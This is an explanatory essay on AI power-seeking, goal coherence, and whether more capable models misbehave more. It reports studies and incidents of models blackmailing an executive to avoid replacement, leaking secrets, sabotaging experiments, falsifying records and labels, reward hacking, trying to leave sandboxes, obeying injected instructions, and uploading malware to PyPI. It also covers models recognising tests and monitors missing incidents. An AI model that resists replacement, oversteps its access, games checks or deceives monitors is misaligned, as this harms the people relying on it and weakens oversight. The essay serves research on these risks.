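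Bostrom also allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might drop part of a complicated goal that took a lot of storage and would almost never affect its decisions. Survival can matter less to a software agent than Omohundro's list or human experience suggests, since the agent may not mind losing one copy of itself if another copy has the same goal.

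### When seeking power is a poor plan

Weak agents often do better by cooperating. Bostrom notes that seeking resources may not be worth the effort for agents that lack easy ways to acquire and use them, or for agents with equally strong competitors. But an agent that cooperates with people only because this serves its goal could turn against them once it expected to achieve more without them.

Suppose an agent wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Working for its owners is worth 60 to it, taking control of their computers is worth 100, and a failed attempt is worth nothing because they would delete it. With p for the chance of success, it should try to take control only if:

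p × 100 > 60

An agent with a 2% chance of success cooperates, because fighting would be worth only 2. With a 90% chance, fighting is worth 90, so the agent fights. Its goal is the same in both cases. Its chance of success depends on its strength compared with the opposition, so better security could keep that chance low even as the agent improves. Its owners could also make cooperation worth more to it. If cooperation were worth 95, the agent would need a better than 95% chance of success before it fought.

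Now suppose the agent also cares about its owners and counts the harm of taking control as a loss of 50. Success is then worth 50, which is less than the 60 it gets by cooperating. It would cooperate even if it were certain to succeed, so extra capability would not change its choice. If the loss were 20 instead, it would take control once p exceeded 75%.

Greater capability can strengthen an AI system's tendency to seek power, but only if the system's goals make power worth what the system must give up to get it. The system also needs enough agency to make and carry out a plan for gaining power.

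This makes good behaviour by weak agents hard to interpret. When p is 2%, the agent that cares about its owners and the one that doesn't both cooperate, so a developer watching them work would see no difference. They would behave differently only once p rose above 60%, and by then the indifferent agent would probably succeed.

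## Whether capable systems pursue goals consistently

An agent that sought power would have to pursue it over hundreds or thousands of steps. Suppose an AI agent gets each of 10,000 payments wrong by a dollar. If the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be off by about √10,000, or $100. If every error favours the same account, that account gains $10,000. Random errors can still cause serious accidents, as when Replit's agent deleted a database, but a system that errs in the same direction each time can work against people over many steps.

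In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal could explain each entity's behaviour. The entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. These rankings are the judgments of 11 people, who may have found it easier to name the goal of a simpler creature.

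### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The team calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

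error-incoherence = variance / error

A share of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a share of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose two models answer ten three-option questions many times, and both are wrong 40% of the time. The consistent model always gets the same six questions right and chooses the same wrong option on each of the other four. The erratic model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and a 20% chance of choosing each wrong option.

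One way to score them is to write the correct answer as (1, 0, 0) and the wrong ones as (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The squared distance between the correct answer and either wrong one is 2, so both models have an average error of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The erratic model's average answer is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which gives a squared bias of 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24. The remaining 0.56 of its error is variance.

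| | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bias² | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.56 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 70% |

A user could correct the erratic model by asking each question 100 times and taking the most common answer, but repetition wouldn't help with the consistent model.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They also fixed bugs in real software, and the team checked the fixes with automatic tests. Finally, the models answered safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. On one safety question, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample.

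In all these settings, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. The team therefore compared each model's attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the extra variety in answers might come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can plausibly end in more of the available answers than a short one can. The comparison shows that long reasoning and inconsistent errors occur together, but it doesn't establish why.

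By contrast, setting a larger reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer on every question, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in all the leading models except Sonnet 4. This may be because the models used the extra reasoning to catch mistakes.

Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduced incoherence further. When the team averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers from the erratic model in the example would cut its variance to 0.056 and its error-incoherence to 19%. Agents can seldom use this method for their actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

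### Larger models

To study scale, the team sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise while variance itself falls. On hard questions, larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. As an invented example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3, and a large one has 0.1 and 0.2. The large model has half the total error and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is 67% instead of 50%.

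RobertM argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper emphasised the wrong results. For example, larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest. In a later summary, the paper's team describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent" and says its most robust finding is the link between incoherence and longer reasoning.

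The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each model then made 2,048 moves, each starting where the last had ended. Larger models finished closer to the target, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably.

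RobertM objects that the small models missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they had another goal. The same objection applies to the exam questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception, which is statistical bias but doesn't show that the model has a harmful goal.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. If a model learns a badly chosen objective well, its other errors may shrink while the error in the objective remains, so bias would dominate.

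### Rare failures and determined ones

Error-incoherence doesn't depend on how many errors a model makes, so a model that almost never fails can still score close to 1. RobertM points out that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition.

The share can also be high when failures are deliberate. Suppose a model does its job properly in 99% of runs and sabotages it in the other 1%, at random. With a score of 0 for a proper run and 1 for sabotage:

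error = 0.01

bias² = 0.01² = 0.0001

variance = 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099

The model's error-incoherence is 99%, even if it plans each act of sabotage carefully from start to finish. A company that ran it 10,000 times would suffer about 100 acts of sabotage.

A member of the team replied to RobertM that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study compared separate attempts at the same task. It did not test whether errors within a single attempt point in the same direction, the kind of consistency a long harmful plan would need.

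The measure also does not separate the causes of inconsistent behaviour. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may forget an instruction from early in its task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. Researchers could test for forgetting by repeating the instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the agent changes course. The post contains no data to support its prediction that forgetting explains most cases.

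Even a real loss of coherence might not make a system less dangerous. According to *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein estimates the capability a system applies to a goal as roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 50% to 25%, the system still applies five times as much capability to the goal as before. A commenter on RobertM's post gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees but far more capable.

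### Preferences that grow more orderly with scale

*Utility Engineering*, the study that found models' values becoming more alike, also found each model's own preferences becoming more coherent. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapped the order of the options and repeated the question. Then they gave each outcome x an average value μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers:

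P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Fixed values cannot produce a cycle, while choosing at random would produce one in a quarter of all sets of three options. The rate fell sharply as models grew and was below 1% in the largest. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

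Some of these orderly preferences were troubling. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, as Omohundro would have expected, though most were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. These findings come from answers to hypothetical questions, and the study did not show any model resisting a change to its preferences.

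### Testing the preferences

Numbers that fit a model's past choices may not predict its choices in new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by rewriting 100 of the original outcomes in seven versions, from least to most attractive. Models chose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed if it chose better versions at least as often as worse ones against the same alternative.

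The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average, although they nearly always picked the better of two versions when comparing them directly. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time. Reasoning raised those rates to 58%, 74% and 59%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

The test is strict, since a single small dip in a series of seven counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps right 92% of the time would pass only about 61% of the tests. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always gives the same answer regardless of the changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its choices changed little from one version to the next. The results are good evidence that the fitted values are approximate, but weaker evidence that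 the models have no stable preferences.

Another objection is that stating a preference has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on whichever task they chose. On a set of everyday questions, preference cycles were again rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed weakened the correlation to −0.60. On professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

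Wang and colleagues also found consistent preferences that no developer seems to have intended. Models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative. More capable models showed this aversion more strongly. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These tendencies are mild but systematic, so averaging many answers would not remove them.

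Stable preferences may still have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred seven models' values from their choices and correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Blind AI judges preferred the work done for a highly valued outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure for the same kind of comparison to 76.8%.

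When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. So an outcome can affect how well a model works, but the ranking the researchers had measured did not predict when it would.

### Orderly preferences and erratic work

The two main studies, *Utility Engineering* and the one by Hägele's team, are compatible because they treat inconsistency differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) explains that the method in *Utility Engineering* counts leftover inconsistencies as random variation around a fixed value, and Hägele's team measured that kind of variation. A model can therefore have a clear ranking on average and still give different answers from one attempt to the next.

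The tasks also differed in length. Choosing between two outcomes takes a one-letter answer, while repairing software can take dozens of actions. Errors become less consistent as tasks get longer. On easy questions, where the tasks are most alike, both studies found that consistency increased with scale. The difference between choosing an outcome and working towards it also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty predicted its later actions much better than the preferences it stated.

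Hägele's team ran its experiments in the summer of 2025, and models can now do much longer tasks. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours has to keep to its goal through many steps. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have solved Zero Energy in every completed run if it had strayed from the goal at random. Its remaining errors on other tasks might still come mostly from variance, but there must be far fewer of them.

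Agents that get better at difficult tasks don't necessarily produce the same result every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04. The paper's overall reliability measure combines consistency with how well agents cope with small changes and predict their own failures. Across 15 models released over two years, large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

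Feedback may explain why agents do so well on some long tasks. Hägele and colleagues note that variance builds up unless something corrects it. A programming agent gets a correction whenever a test fails, and a hacking agent gets one whenever a password doesn't work. An agent trying to win people's trust over several months would get slower and less certain feedback, so success at programming and hacking is weaker evidence that an agent could carry out such a plan.

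## Whether more capable models misbehave more

An agent that can keep to a goal for days can do more damage if the goal is harmful, so it matters whether more capable models are also more inclined to misbehave. Comparing commercial models can't easily settle this, because newer models usually have different training data and post-training as well as more compute, and any of these could change their behaviour.

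### Models that differ mainly in compute

Held and colleagues came closest to isolating compute. They trained 85 models on each of three datasets: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and web pages mixed with machine-written rephrasings. Within each dataset, the models differed mainly in size and amount of training text.

Held's team gave these models 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues (2022). That paper found that larger models more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Held's team sorted the questions into five groups and measured the average probability each model gave to the risky answers.

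With more compute, models agreed more with statements about improving themselves, gaining influence and copying themselves. Agreement with statements about scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals, hardly changed. Agreement with statements about resisting correction was flat or fell. The changes, in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, were:

| Type of statement | Openly licensed text | Filtered web pages | Web pages and rephrasings |
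|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Resisting correction | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

These effects are small. Average agreement stayed between about 49% and 53% for every type of statement, and the steepest slope in the table would lower it by only 2.3 points over a millionfold increase in compute. A model that doesn't understand a yes-or-no question will favour each answer about half the time, so some of the change may come from models understanding the questions better.

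The largest models were pretrained with 10^20 FLOP, about a six-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute, and received no further training. Agreeing with a statement is also very different from acting on it. The study is reasonable evidence that better text prediction doesn't by itself make small models endorse scheming, but it can't show what happens once developers turn much larger models into agents.

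### Agents that follow too many instructions

In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten trained agents would do things the user had not asked for. They adapted 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as repairing a damaged code repository. In each task, they removed a necessary detail from the user's instruction and put it somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a comment in a file. They placed an irrelevant instruction beside it, such as one to create an extra file.

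Their score for task alignment is:

task alignment = share of tasks solved after seeing the detail × share of irrelevant instructions ignored

The first share counts only tasks that the agent could solve with the original instructions, which stops the score from simply measuring skill. Five of the agents had these results:

| Agent | Original tasks solved | Solved after seeing the detail | Irrelevant instructions ignored | Task alignment |
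|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent and made the best use of the details, but it obeyed nearly three-quarters of the irrelevant instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved almost as many of the original tasks and obeyed only 6% of the irrelevant instructions. Across all ten agents, the correlation between tasks solved and task alignment is about 0.3. Without Claude Opus 4.7 it is about −0.3, so these results don't establish a trend in either direction.

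The irrelevant instructions were harmless, and many agents that followed them also finished the user's task. The agents were too obedient, which is a different problem from having harmful goals of their own. This obedience could still be dangerous if a criminal put instructions where an agent would read them. Mavali and colleagues tried six defences against these attacks. The defences mostly worked by making agents ignore useful details along with the inserted instructions.

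### Blackmail and leaks in simulated companies

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models for what it called "agentic misalignment", in which an agent deliberately chooses a harmful act that nobody requested. Each model managed email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the model's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning that aim, that an executive planned to replace the model that day, and that the executive was having an affair.

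In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did. In a second scenario, the model could leak confidential military blueprints to a company that shared the model's goal, and it faced no threat of replacement.

Four of the models also appear in the capability index that Kaplan published, so their behaviour can be compared with their general ability:

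| Model | Capability index | Blackmail | Leaked blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 67% | 42% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 132.9 | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140.5 | 65% | 4% |

OpenAI's more capable model misbehaved much more than its predecessor, while Anthropic's misbehaved less. The test's design may have exaggerated both differences. Anthropic had adjusted the scenarios to make Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, which probably raised their rates. GPT-4o may have blackmailed less often partly because it was slower to identify the opportunity.

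Anthropic also ran the scenarios without the threat or the conflict over goals. No model then blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked the blueprints, in one run out of 100. With the threat alone, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, even though the emails promised that its replacement would have the same goals. Instrumental convergence would predict this, but the models also gave other motives in their written reasoning. Some wrote that they distrusted the promise, and others wrote that shutting them down would hurt the company.

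How often Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints depended heavily on its assigned goal. Anthropic tested eight goals. The model leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when told to promote individual autonomy, but in only 2% when told to put ethical principles first.

These rates don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, because Anthropic deliberately made the harmless options look hopeless. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive was unreachable. The models generally preferred ethical methods when those were available.

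### Better audit results and larger risks

Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward achieved perfect scores on the agentic misalignment tests, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it did not publish Haiku 4.5's full results because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests. If more capable models recognise more tests and behave better in them, part of the apparent improvement between generations may not be real.

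Anthropic also tests its models with automated audits, in which one AI system puts another through many simulated situations. It publishes the results in "system cards", documents about a new model's abilities and safety. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned yet but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models.

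*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of the card, explains that a more skilled model can do more harm when it misbehaves, and may choose complicated methods that are harder for people to check. Expected harm can therefore rise even if the model misbehaves less often.

Later audits don't show a steady trend. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 about as well aligned as Opus 4.8, then rated Opus 5 better than both and Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5.

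Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release also did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 could be. During a hacking exercise, a mistake by the testers left the model connected to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

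Anthropic then built simulated tests based on the incident. In one, the model had to complete a hacking exercise that it could not solve within the rules. In another, it had an ordinary programming task that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was working. The results for five models were:

| Model | Runs with severely harmful actions | Runs with attempts to leave the sandbox |
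|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did much worse than Opus 4.8 in the sandbox test, although the earlier audits had rated them about equal. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 but misbehaved far less, so greater capability can't fully explain Mythos 5's poor results. Anthropic suspects that the main cause of these differences is "reward hacking", in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring of its training tasks.

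The percentages are uncertain because the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, their output had correctly described the environment as simulated.

### Different models fail different tests

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in 14 newer models from six companies. Three of their tests show how much the results depend on the scenario.

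In the first, an AI company orders an experiment that the model has reason to object to, and the model can secretly sabotage it. In the second, a company founder asks the model to help tidy the accounts, which involves hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, the model has to label whether another model followed instructions. The other model refused on ethical grounds, and a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models.

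| Model | Covert sabotage | Altered company records | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 30% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 100% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 65% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 5% | 74.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in the sabotage test and best in the labelling test. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never altered the records but usually gave the false label. An overall misbehaviour score and its correlation with capability would both depend on how many tests of each kind the score included.

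Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They ran each model only 20 times in the sabotage and fraud tests, so GPT-5.5's true rate of altering records could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. They also developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models. The labelling test used a Claude model's refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, such as mass surveillance, and other companies' models might give false labels to protect different values.

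### Changing propensity through training

Developers can change how often a model misbehaves without making it much more or less capable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in Anthropic's tests. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, with little about acting as an agent. In the blackmail scenario, the models apparently fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AI characters, including those in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

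The team gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Further training | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About 30 million tokens in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
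| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice was as effective as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, although the advice contained only conversations, with no examples of an agent taking actions. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

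Three million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining, so Sonnet 4's general abilities presumably stayed much the same. If so, nearly all of the fall from 22% to 1% came from a change in propensity.

Such improvements often don't extend to other situations. Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the three scenarios but not in broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Such training can make a model look safe by removing only the fault being tested.

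The advice to users also improved results on the broader audit, so the problem isn't inevitable. But most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and the team doesn't know how well the methods will work on more capable ones.

Training can also make a model misbehave more. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a simulated chance to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary version of Opus 4.8 never did. Anthropic kept the attack technically simple so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

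### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

Suppose a test of honesty asks 100 factual questions and counts every wrong answer as a lie. A model that knows 60 of the answers scores 60%, and one that knows 90 scores 90%. The more capable model looks more honest even if both always give the answer they consider most likely, because the test measures only knowledge.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues checked how many safety tests have this problem. They tested a range of models and combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one capability score. Then they measured how closely the models' scores on each safety test followed their capability scores. Scores on some popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge followed capability closely, so a company could report better "safety" just by training a more capable model. Scores on other safety tests had little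 connection with capability or got worse as it rose, as with tests of dangerous biology knowledge, which more capable models have more of.

One solution is to compare each model with others of similar ability. If models of that ability typically score 70 on a safety test and a new one scores 80, the 10-point difference is better evidence of safety work than the score of 80. Mavali and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by leaving out tasks that an agent could not do.

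A safety score can still be useful if it correlates highly with capability. For example, a model that knows more medicine is less likely to harm a patient by accident. But the score can't show whether the model would also behave well if it had a reason not to.

The error can also be in the opposite direction when the misbehaviour takes skill. A weak model that can't work out how to blackmail someone will get a perfect score on a blackmail test, so a more capable model may seem to have worse motives when it only has more options. Anthropic's simple version of the Hugging Face attack avoids most of this problem.

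### Whether the tests show scheming

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper controls, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its findings in exaggerated terms. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

Their example of an anecdote is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and also did the web browsing, which GPT-4 could not do.

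A study of AI models cheating at chess defined cheating to include unexpected moves that might confuse the opponent, so it could count an ordinary bad move as cheating. The evidence against OpenAI's o3 was stronger, because o3 tried to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of games.

Recent work answers some of these criticisms. Almost all of the misbehaviour in Anthropic's blackmail study disappeared in the control runs. In a more precise experiment, Lynch and colleagues kept the transcripts in their labelling test the same but told the model that the false label, not the true one, would discourage the behaviour it described. Opus 4.8's rate of false labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, which is strong evidence that the expected consequences affected its answers.

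Summerfield and colleagues also argue that many scenarios only show a model choosing between conflicting instructions. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then gave it information favouring another, it might switch between them, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. This explanation doesn't fully account for the blackmail results. Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail even when Anthropic gave it no particular goal. When it had a goal, it still committed blackmail 37% of the time after being explicitly told not to exploit personal affairs, down from 96% without that instruction.

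Their objection to words such as "pretending" is harder to answer. They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to commit crimes. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude seemed to treat the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story, which supports this comparison.

But a model with real tools can cause harm whether or not it is playing a role. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into reversing the decision.

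Neither side can yet say how often models scheme or act recklessly in ordinary use. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own training and testing. It examined the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found four incidents of that severity, all in hacking exercises. This suggests that such behaviour is rare, but few of the other transcripts may have put the model in a similar situation. Claude reviewed the transcripts and may also have missed some incidents. Another of Anthropic's AI monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that the internet was simulated.

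## Tools, permissions and access

Mythos 5 could upload its malicious package to PyPI only because its testers had mistakenly left it connected to the real internet. On an isolated machine, the same model could have attempted the same upload, but nobody outside would have installed the package. The harm a model's tendencies cause depends on the tools, permissions and access it has.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call these means "affordances" in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). They distinguish three senses in which a system can do something:

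- Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do if it had whatever means the act required.
- Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the means it has.
- Its reachable capabilities are what it can do now, plus what it could do with any further means it could obtain from its present position.

With C(M) for the set of things a system can do with means M, and M₀ for its present means:

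contextual = C(M₀)

reachable = C(M) for every M it could obtain starting from M₀, taken together

absolute = C(M) for every possible M, taken together

New access enlarges a system's contextual capabilities and often its reachable capabilities, but not its absolute capabilities. For example, a chatbot stored as files has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but nobody can talk to it until someone loads it onto a computer. Sharkey and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could find a calculator on the web, so with web access the sum would be within its reachable capabilities.

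Safety tests that supply everything a task needs measure absolute capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, instead uses "capabilities" to mean the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it already has. Its principle that systems with more capabilities are riskier is therefore largely about access to tools and resources.

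### A model that can write payment instructions

Suppose a model can fill in a payment instruction correctly and knows how to submit one through a bank's software. A company with $200,000 in its account could give the model any of three levels of access:

| Access to the account | What the model can do now | What it could come to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Write an instruction for somebody else to submit | Move money, if a person submits the instruction or gives it access |
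| Read only | Also see the balance, the suppliers and past payments | Move money in the same way, with a better chance of convincing the person |
| Authority to pay | Send money itself | Buy other means, such as computing power or people's help |

The model's absolute capabilities are the same in every row. Even read access adds risk, because a model that can see a genuine supplier's name and usual charges could write a much more convincing false invoice. A model with authority to make payments would not need to convince anyone.

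A spending limit caps the damage the model can do, much as a lack of capability does. If the bank blocks payments above a total of $2,000 a day and an accountant checks the account every five days, the company can lose at most $10,000 between checks. The bank's software has to enforce the limit, because the model might not follow a limit that appears only in its prompt. The cap also applies only to what the model can do now. If the model could persuade the accountant to raise the limit, its reachable capabilities would include larger payments.

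### What intelligence can replace or obtain

Greater intelligence makes up for a lack of some means but not others:

| Means | Can more intelligence replace it? | Can it help to obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Partly, by inference | Yes, by searching and asking |
| Software tools | Sometimes | Yes, by writing them |
| Credentials | No | Yes, by requesting, finding or stealing them |
| Money | Partly, by finding cheaper methods | Yes, by earning it or by fraud |
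| Physical equipment | Rarely | Yes, with money or people's help |
| Other AI systems | Partly, if one strong model can do the work of several | Yes, if the system can get computing power |
| People | For much computer work, but not for a legally required signature | Yes, by persuading or paying them |

An AI system can often work out information that nobody has given it, such as a company's approximate costs from its published prices, but it can't work out a random password. A password of 12 characters chosen at random from the 94 on a standard keyboard has 94^12, or about 4.8 × 10^23, possible values. At a billion guesses a second, finding the right one would take about 7.5 million years on average. Even a more intelligent system would have to find the password written down, get somebody to reveal it, or discover a flaw that made the password unnecessary.

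Intelligence can replace some software tools but not others. A model that can reliably add six-digit numbers doesn't need a calculator for that. However, in an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Claude can read a receipt but can't file it without access to the company's expense software.

AI can also help make new tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. Each server is a small program that offers one or more tools. The share of new servers with visible signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A shortage of programmers therefore limits the supply of tools less than it used to, though AI assistance doesn't mean that an agent decided to expand what it could do.

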